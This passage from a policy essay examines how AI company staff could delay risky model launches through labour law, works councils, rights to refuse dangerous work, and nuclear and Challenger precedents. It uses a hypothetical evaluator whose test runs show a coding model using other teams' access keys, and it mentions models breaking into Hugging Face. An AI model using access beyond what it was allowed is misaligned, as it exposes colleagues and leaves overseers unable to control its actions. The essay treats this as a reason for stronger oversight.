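*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the launch-day list, on which 267 signatories, or about 24%, were anonymous. Almost half of the signatories of the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter were anonymous. People are probably more willing to give their names when their executives have signed, but executives are also more willing to sign a statement that doesn't require them to change anything.

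The broad wording also hid disagreements. In comments collected in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, one OpenAI signatory wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while another opposed stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, thought the statement understated the danger of extinction.

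A count that thezvi reproduces suggests that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed the statement, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The percentages are rough because the employee numbers come from LinkedIn. Some employees who did not sign may have agreed with the statement or never seen it.

The next day, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on developers to agree a pacing framework immediately, according to the New York State Assembly (2026). By then the list had passed 1,300 names. Fortune (2026) links the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to this growing concern. But OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face earlier in July, which also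 gave the companies a strong reason to pause. It is therefore hard to say how much the statement contributed.

### When American law protects people who act together

Employees are unlikely to lose their jobs for signing a statement that their chief executive has also signed. Those who write a letter that executives dislike may need the protection of section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act. It covers employees who engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Activity is concerted if people act together, or if one person tries to persuade others to join in. An engineer who complains only on her own behalf usually isn't protected.

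The activity must also relate to the workers' interests as employees. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected seven machinists who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) it held that political advocacy can be protected too, but that some causes are too remote from employees' interests to qualify.

Complaints about product safety often fail this test. In 2004 the NLRB refused to protect nursing-home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were worried about the residents and not about their own working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians for disloyalty. During a contract dispute, they had handed out leaflets that attacked the station's programmes but did not mention the dispute.

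Suppose the evaluator with nine bad runs out of 150 persuades several colleagues to act with her.

| What they do together | Whether section 7 probably protects them |
|---|---|
| Ask for more testers because they are working every weekend | Yes |
| Ask the company not to punish anyone for reporting bad results | Yes |
| Object that the model could use their own passwords and leave them to take the blame | Possibly |
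| Ask the company to delay a public release because it might hurt customers | Probably not |
| Keep working but refuse every task connected with the launch | Probably not |

The third row suggests that staff may have a better claim over internal deployment than over a public release, because an internal model is also equipment they work with. The fifth row matters for anyone planning a research strike in the United States, where labour law generally does not protect employees who stay at work but choose which of their duties to perform. Employees have more protection if they stop work completely over a working condition, but the company can often hire permanent replacements for them.

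The Act does not cover supervisors, including anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees. Courts have also excluded managers who help to set company policy. A head of safety almost certainly has no protection under section 7, and a senior researcher who runs a team may have none. If a company gave the evaluator real authority to decide which models it deploys, she might legally become a manager and lose her protection. The Act also excludes independent contractors.

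Employees have six months from the retaliation to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. If they win, they can get their jobs and lost pay back, but not punitive damages.

### What a German works council can block

In Germany, staff representatives have stronger powers over fewer subjects. Employees at a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. Under the Works Constitution Act, management must inform the council about some plans, consult it about others, and get its agreement on certain matters, including the use of technical systems that could monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

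Suppose the evaluator's EU colleague works in Munich, and the new coding model records what each engineer asks it to do. If management starts using the model there without the works council's agreement, the council can ask a court to stop it. If the two sides can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair who can break a tie. The council can therefore delay the Munich deployment by weeks or months, which is more than the evaluator, her manager's critics or the EU's AI Office could do by next week.

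But the council's right concerns monitoring. An agreement might restrict which managers can read the records without stopping the model from using other teams' access keys. A council concerned about the keys could try to use the delay to bargain over them, though the conciliation committee could settle the monitoring question without addressing the keys. Meanwhile, the deployment in California would go ahead on schedule.

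The right also does not always apply to AI tools. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to block ChatGPT at a company where employees used it through their own accounts. The court found that the tool did not let the employer monitor employees, because the employer could not see the data.

Product safety falls mostly outside the works council's powers because the Act protects people in their role as employees and leaves decisions about what to sell to the company. A council has a say in rules that protect staff from injury or illness, and in some countries safety representatives can stop work that endangers employees. But a model that might help a customer spread a pathogen mainly endangers people outside the company. Companies with more than 100 permanent employees must inform an economic committee of staff about their business plans, but they can withhold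 information if disclosing it would endanger trade secrets.

Employees have more influence over products at large German companies. If a company has more than 2,000 employees in Germany, they generally elect half of its supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. The shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a casting vote in a tie. Employee directors could raise an unsafe launch with the board, and if they all voted together, they would need only one shareholder director for a majority. An American developer's Munich office is unlikely to have that many employees, and even if it did, its board would not control a decision made in California.

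Works council members are much better protected than the evaluator. The company can normally dismiss a member only for serious misconduct, and it needs consent from the council or a court. In exchange, members must keep trade secrets and may not call strikes.

### Whether staff representatives should have a say over deployments

The evaluator's manager can guess who sent an anonymous warning, because only about four people have read the logs. A staff representative with a right to see the test results before every deployment would not need a tip-off, and her questions would not point to a particular employee. She could also keep asking questions after the company had reassigned or dismissed whoever ran the tests.

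Representatives without such a right can find out about a plan too late. In November 2026 Google announced that schools which turned off its Gemini tools would lose access to Google Search from the following year. An engineer said in Mother Jones' *Google workers tell their employer not to punish schools that don't want AI* (2026) that most workers had not known of the plan beforehand. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents more than 1,000 workers but has no recognised right to bargain with Google, organised a petition that hundreds signed. Google's leaders acknowledged the petition but did not respond to its demands.

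Staff are also safer from dismissal when many of them act together. Google dismissed 28 protesters in 2024, but it could hardly have dismissed all 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter. This protection is strongest for causes that are already popular, so it helps less when only a few people know about a danger.

Staff also share some of the risk, since they are the first to deal with an internal model that leaks passwords or damages code. But they share the gains too, which may be larger. At a company that pays its staff in shares, members who would lose money from a delay could vote out a representative who asked for one. A union might also trade a right to refuse for higher pay, particularly if most members never expected to use that right.

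Another objection is that nobody outside the company elected these representatives. This objection is stronger when staff try to overrule an elected government, as they would if DeepMind's union stopped the Pentagon from using Gemini. People who think the military should have the best available AI could reasonably ask why a thousand researchers in London should decide otherwise. The objection is weaker when staff ask the company to finish a test before a launch, because the public didn't elect the executives either.

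Staff also disagree among themselves. Liguori told The Intercept that her colleagues broadly oppose autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but are much more divided over military AI in general. A union that spoke for all 1,200 of them on military contracts would misrepresent many. An individual right to refuse avoids this problem because colleagues who accept the work can continue it.

The evidence more clearly supports giving staff representatives a right to information and a way to raise concerns with the board than giving them a veto. As with individual employees, a mistaken warning usually does less harm than a mistaken halt. Members would also press representatives to use a veto to win concessions on pay.

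### Whether a strike still matters when AI does more of the work

Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, argues that objections from staff work partly because AI companies worry about hiring and keeping talent. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want to organise now, before the company can claim that automation has made them replaceable.

They have some reason to hurry. By June 2026, according to Nolan, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code it merged into its own codebase. Suppose AI systems do a share *a* of a developer's work, and a fraction *s* of the staff go on strike. If the AI systems can carry on without the strikers, the company loses

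*s* × (1 − *a*)

of its output. With 40% of staff on strike, it loses 40% if AI does none of the work, but only 8% if AI does 80% of it.

This calculation assumes that the AI systems can work without the strikers. If people still have to choose the experiments, review the code and fix failures, and nobody else can cover for them, a strike by 40% of staff could stop about 40% of the work even when AI writes nearly all of the code. Each striker would withhold far more output than before, because each had been supervising more of it. The length of time the company could keep going without the people who check the code is therefore a better guide to bargaining power than the share of code that AI writes.

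Executives could shorten the list of those people by letting AI systems review one another. This would save money and weaken a strike, but it would also remove some of the employees most likely to notice an unsafe model. Staff who want to keep their leverage therefore share an interest with the public in rules that require a person to approve important steps, such as giving a model access to new systems. If the company can't replace that person quickly, even a small strike could delay a deployment.

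## The right to stop dangerous work in other industries

A strike needs many people, but in some industries one worker can lawfully refuse a dangerous task, and one safety representative can halt a team's work until an official inspects it. A similar right would let the evaluator delay next week's launch while someone else reads her logs. But legislators wrote most of these rights to protect workers from injury on the job, and she is worried about harm to other people.

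### One worker's refusal in the United States

The facts of *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*, a 1980 U.S. Supreme Court case, show how narrow the American right to refuse dangerous work is. At a Whirlpool factory in Ohio, maintenance workers cleared fallen parts off a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. In June 1974 one of them fell through it and died. The company then forbade anyone to step on the screen or its frames.

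Two workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the screen was unsafe. They complained to the maintenance superintendent and the safety director, and Deemer called the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The next night their foreman told them to work on an old section of the screen, apparently against the company's new rule. They refused, and Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

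A Labor Department regulation protects a refusal like theirs if it meets these conditions:

- The worker refuses in good faith and has no reasonable alternative.
- A reasonable person in the same position would conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury.
- There is too little time to remove the danger through the usual enforcement channels, such as an inspection.
- Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to correct the danger and failed to get it corrected.

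The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation, partly because it gives workers little power over anyone else. They may keep themselves out of danger, but they cannot order the employer to fix the hazard or clear their colleagues from the area. The regulation does not require the employer to pay them while they refuse to work. If a court later finds that they acted unreasonably or in bad faith, the employer may discipline or dismiss them.

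A worker therefore has to guess what a court will think, possibly years later. The Whirlpool ruling came more than five and a half years after the two men refused, and it left open whether the company owed them the six hours' pay. OSHA's own investigators have misapplied the test, according to U.S. Department of Labor (2016). In one example, a worker called a manufacturer for safety information about a chemical, and his employer then told him to train his replacement. He refused and was fired. Investigators dismissed his complaint as an invalid work refusal, although he had also done several other things that the law protects.

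American inspectors cannot close a dangerous workplace on their own authority either. The government must ask a federal court for an order. Congress considered letting inspectors close workplaces for a few days on their own, but opponents feared that one official could badly damage a business without a judge's approval. After the fatal fall at Whirlpool, the government told the company to remove the hazard immediately and proposed a $600 penalty. Whirlpool contested this, and nearly five years after the accident a review commission gave it another six months to comply.

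### From refusal to official decision in Canada

Canadian workers in federally regulated industries, such as banking and railways, get an official decision much sooner. The Government of Canada's *Canada Labour Code* (1985) sets out the procedure:

1. The employee refuses the work and tells the employer without delay.
2. The employer immediately investigates with the employee present and writes a report. If it agrees that there is a danger, it must act at once.
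3. If they still disagree, the employee can keep refusing and must inform the workplace safety committee. One committee member from the staff and one from management investigate and report to the employer.
4. The employer decides whether a danger exists. An employee who disagrees may continue to refuse, and the employer must immediately notify a federal labour official, the Head of Compliance and Enforcement.
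5. The official investigates, unless the complaint is trivial, in bad faith or better suited to another procedure.
6. If the official finds a danger, the employee may refuse until the employer has carried out the official's directions. Otherwise the employee must return to work, but has ten days to appeal to a labour board.

The employee may keep refusing while the official investigates, and does not have to predict the official's decision. She is normally paid until the end of the shift, and her employer can reclaim those wages only if she knew that she had no grounds.

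During the official's investigation, the Code allows the employer to give the task only to a colleague who is qualified, knows about the refusal and the reasons for it, and will not be in danger as far as the employer can reasonably tell. PSAC's *Right to refuse dangerous work*, a guide from a Canadian public service union, describes a stricter rule for federal civil servants, under which nobody else may do the task until the employer has notified the labour minister of the continued refusal.

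If a manager at an AI company had to explain an engineer's reasons for refusing a task before giving it to a colleague, the colleague would know about the problem and could refuse too.

The Code has two exceptions that would matter at an AI company. Employees may not refuse work if refusing would directly endanger someone else. An equivalent rule would stop engineers from leaving a released model unmonitored in protest. Employees also may not refuse over a danger that is a normal condition of their employment. A developer could misuse that exception by arguing that unpredictable models are a normal part of frontier research.

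UCTE's *Dangerous work advisory from the Government of Canada* quotes the Code's definition of danger, which covers hazards that could seriously or imminently threaten anyone exposed to them. But the right to refuse a task applies only to dangers to the employee or another employee, so an engineer could not use it to protect a model's customers.

### Representatives who can halt work in Sweden and Australia

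Swedish workplaces with at least five regular workers must have a safety representative, whom the local union usually appoints. According to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, the representative can suspend work that poses a serious and immediate threat to the life or health of an employee or hired worker. If the employer disagrees, it can ask the authority to decide, and the work stays suspended in the meantime.

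The representative must normally ask the employer to fix the danger first. The form in *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), from the Swedish paper workers' union Pappers, records the work, the danger, and the feared consequences if the work continues. It also records any proposed remedy and management's view, so an inspector who receives it can see at once what the two sides disagree about.

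Swedish law frees the safety representative from liability for losses that a stop causes, which matters when an hour's delay can cost more than a year's salary. According to *Skyddsombudets rättigheter*, a guide from the trade union confederation LO, an employer who obstructs a representative owes damages. Workers who obey a stop can face legal consequences only if the representative had no good reason for it.

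Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, which every state except Victoria has adopted, gives a similar power to workers' elected representatives. A trained representative can direct members of her work group to stop work if she has a reasonable concern about a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard. She has to consult the employer first unless the danger is too urgent. The workers keep their pay but must do suitable alternative work if the employer offers it. Either side can ask the regulator to send an inspector.

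A court or tribunal can disqualify an Australian representative who uses the power for an improper purpose. This partly answers the worry that staff would use a veto over deployments to win concessions on pay, because a representative who did that could be disqualified while others kept the power.

### How often representatives stop work, and how often officials agree

Swedish safety representatives rarely order a stop that the employer disputes. The Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket) handled 103 stops in each of 2021 and 2022, 90 in 2023, 76 in 2024 and 112 in 2025. Employers brought these cases to the authority, so the figures probably omit many stops that employers accepted.

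Sweden has about 96,000 safety representatives, according to union figures in Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024). That works out to about one disputed stop for every 860 representatives in 2025. Representatives can also ask the authority to intervene while work continues, which is slower. They did this 469 times in 2025, more than four times the number of disputed stops.

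Restraint is only one possible reason for the low numbers. In focus groups for the same report, union participants said that some people don't become representatives because they fear falling out with managers and colleagues, and that people in insecure jobs are particularly reluctant. Some workers who would have stopped dangerous work may therefore never take the role.

Arbetsmiljöverket's annual report does not state how many stops the authority upheld. The authority inspected the workplace in 51 of the 112 cases in 2025, and in about 48% of cases over the five years. In many of the others, it got the two sides to find their own solution and made no decision, and it decided some from documents and phone calls. The doctoral thesis *Skyddsombud i allas intresse* examined 200 earlier stops and concluded that representatives serve individual employees as well as their union. No comparable national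 count seems to exist for Australia.

When Canada's federal government proposed a narrower definition of danger in 2013, it said that officials had found no danger in more than 80% of individual refusals over the previous ten years. Employers fix the most obvious dangers before an official hears of them, so this figure doesn't show that 80% of all refusals were mistaken. It does suggest that when an employer and a worker still disagree after two internal investigations, the official usually sides with the employer. An AI company should expect many disputed stops to prove unnecessary and plan for the cost.

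### Danger to people outside the workplace

A few American laws let workers refuse dangerous work to protect the public. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* explains that a seaman may refuse a duty that he reasonably fears would seriously injure himself, other seamen or the public. A reasonable person would have to agree that the danger was real, and the seaman must first ask his employer to correct it. Truck drivers have a similar right to refuse to drive a dangerous vehicle. Like ships and trucks, AI models can injure bystanders during ordinary work, but no equivalent law covers the people who release them.

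Britain has a more general rule. Under section 100 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer may not dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger he reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v. City Restaurants* (1999), a chef claimed he had lost his job for refusing to cook food he thought was unfit to eat. An employment tribunal rejected the claim because it took "other persons" to mean his fellow workers. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the words include the public and sent the case back.

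This is the most useful precedent for an engineer who refuses to help release a dangerous model. It applies to DeepMind's staff in London even if their union never wins recognition. They need no minimum period of service, and the law does not cap their compensation. Unlike an engineer in California, they don't have to show that the release would break any law.

But the chef's customers were about to eat the food. Suppose a DeepMind researcher refuses to prepare a model that gives expert-level help with spreading a pathogen, and the release is tomorrow. The danger is serious, but nobody gets hurt unless a user decides to misuse the model and has the skill to succeed, so a tribunal might decide that the danger is not imminent. The evaluator's case would be weaker still, because she would have to explain how a model that uses other teams' access keys could injure anyone.

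The tribunal would also ask whether refusing was an appropriate step, given what the researcher knew and the advice available to her. A chef who refuses to cook a meal may well prevent it from being served, but the researcher's refusal protects nobody if a colleague can do the same task within hours. Britain's rule protects her job but does not delay the release, and the company might argue that she should have gone to the board.

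### Nuclear plants

Nuclear power is the closest comparison, because a mistake inside a plant can injure people who live miles away and have no say in how it runs. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects employees of American plants and of their contractors who report suspected violations of nuclear safety law. It also protects those who refuse to take part in an unlawful practice, provided they have told the employer what they think is illegal. Employees who are punished for either have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the report or refusal contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

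Like California's, the protection for refusal applies only when the refused work would be illegal. In practice it covers more than California's, because nuclear plants operate under detailed licences and technical rules, and a serious safety problem often violates one of them. An AI developer in California is bound mainly by a framework it wrote itself.

The Labor Department has also protected nuclear workers who refused unsafe work in good faith. In a 1984 decision, the Secretary of Labor held that this protection ends once responsible managers, and government inspectors where appropriate, have investigated the hazard, found it safe and adequately explained why. To end the evaluator's protection under such a rule, her manager would have to show her why he thinks a quirk of the test environment caused most of the nine bad runs, rather than just repeat his decision.

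The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, can punish retaliation itself by fining the company or suspending its licence. This gives executives a stronger reason to leave critics alone than the $10,000 penalty in California's Labor Code. The NRC can also close a plant quickly. In March 1987 it received information that control room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty, and about a week later it ordered the plant to shut down.

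An industry standard endorsed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives reactor operators the authority to shut down a reactor, without waiting for the commission, when they determine that its safety is in jeopardy. Operators hold personal licences and train for this decision on simulators. The standard therefore limits this authority to a small, qualified group, which avoids most of the false alarms that would follow if every employee had it. OpenAI has a similar rule that certain teams must pause work after an unresolved security alert, but the company can change it without asking anyone.

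### The regulator's procedure for dissent

The NRC also has a formal procedure for its own staff's disagreements about safety, which it calls differing professional opinions. An employee who thinks the agency has taken a wrong position objects in writing. A senior manager appoints a panel, usually of three people, including one chosen from names the employee has suggested. The panel writes a report, the manager decides, and the employee can appeal to a more senior official. The employee can also ask the agency to publish the documents.

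Michael Peck used the procedure in 2013. He had been the NRC's senior inspector at Diablo Canyon, a plant on the California coast, and he argued that it should not operate until its owner had shown that key equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his opinion in 2014 and then his appeal, and the plant kept running throughout.

Peck got a much better hearing than most people who disagree with their managers. The panel member the employee nominates can explain technical points the others might miss, and a written decision makes it harder to dismiss an objection without answering it. But the procedure takes months and doesn't suspend the disputed decision. If the dispute were about a launch next week, the panel would decide too late to stop it, and its decision would mostly serve as a record of who had been right.

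### The decision to launch Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was unusually cold for Florida, and two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature at any earlier launch.

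NASA officials objected strongly, and Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Boisjoly and Thompson argued their case again. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers present did not poll the engineers and agreed to recommend a launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so another manager signed it in Utah. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

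The engineers had escalated as far as they could that night, and McDonald had refused to sign, but neither act delayed the launch. His signature was a formality because the company could use somebody else's. NASA's top launch officials never learned that Thiokol had first advised against launching. A rule that sent any unresolved objection directly to them might have been enough to delay it.

According to Boisjoly's later testimony, the engineers also had to prove that it was unsafe to fly, when NASA usually made contractors prove that it was safe. They had too little data from cold launches to do so. Similarly, the evaluator's nine bad runs do not prove that the model will misuse access keys in real work, but her manager has not proved that it won't. With a decision due by next week, whichever side has to supply the proof will probably lose the argument.

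It is less clear that every engineer should have had a veto. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal, because several shuttles had landed safely with it, and that the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. An engineer with a veto might have used it before one of those earlier flights and looked foolish afterwards. A short halt while someone independent examined the data would have been easier to defend, since waiting for warmer weather would probably have delayed the launch by only a few days.

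After losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, NASA gave its engineering and safety officials authority independent of project managers and created a formal process for raising dissent to higher levels. An AI company could copy this independence by having its head of safety report to the board, so that an executive who wants a launch cannot replace the person who objects to it.

### What could apply to a model release

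| Feature | Where it comes from | Whether it needs an outside inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a replacement why a colleague refused | Canada | No |
| Joint investigation by staff and management | Canada | No |
| Protection for refusing in order to protect the public | Britain; American seamen and truck drivers | No, but a court decides afterwards |
| A duty to explain why the work is safe before the refusal must end | American nuclear plants | Not always |
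| A panel member whom the dissenter suggests | The NRC | No |
| Authority for trained staff to stop in an emergency | American nuclear plants | No, but somebody must decide when to restart |
| A halt that lasts until an official decides | Sweden | Yes |

A company could adopt most of these measures now. Only the Swedish halt would reliably delay a release that executives want, and it works because an inspector can settle the dispute quickly. Suppose a developer lets either of two safety representatives halt a launch, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly halting a safe model. About 10% of safe launches would then be halted by mistake. If an inspector takes three days to decide, the delay averages about seven hours across all safe launches. If the decision takes 90 days, the average is almost nine days, and a company whose launch is wrongly halted may lose its lead over a rival.

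No government body currently seems able to decide that fast about an AI model. The EU's AI Office aims to give whistleblowers feedback within three months, and California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law. Outside assessors such as METR have the expertise, but they depend on the developer for access and cannot order it to do anything. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could meet within a day, but it is part of the company.

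Inspectors also have an easier job in a factory, where they can see that a screen is loose. Two experts can study the same test logs from an AI model for a week and still disagree. METR's staff member needed three weeks at Anthropic to examine part of one monitoring system. An official who had three days to decide whether a model was dangerous would often have to guess.

In that time, he could answer the narrower question of whether the company has finished a particular test. The evaluator and her manager disagree about whether the test environment caused the bad runs. A representative could halt the launch until the company had repeated the 150 runs in a corrected environment and shown her the results. The inspector would then only have to check that the company had done so. The evaluator and her manager might also disagree about the new logs, but the manager could no longer launch the model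 before the most obvious test was done.
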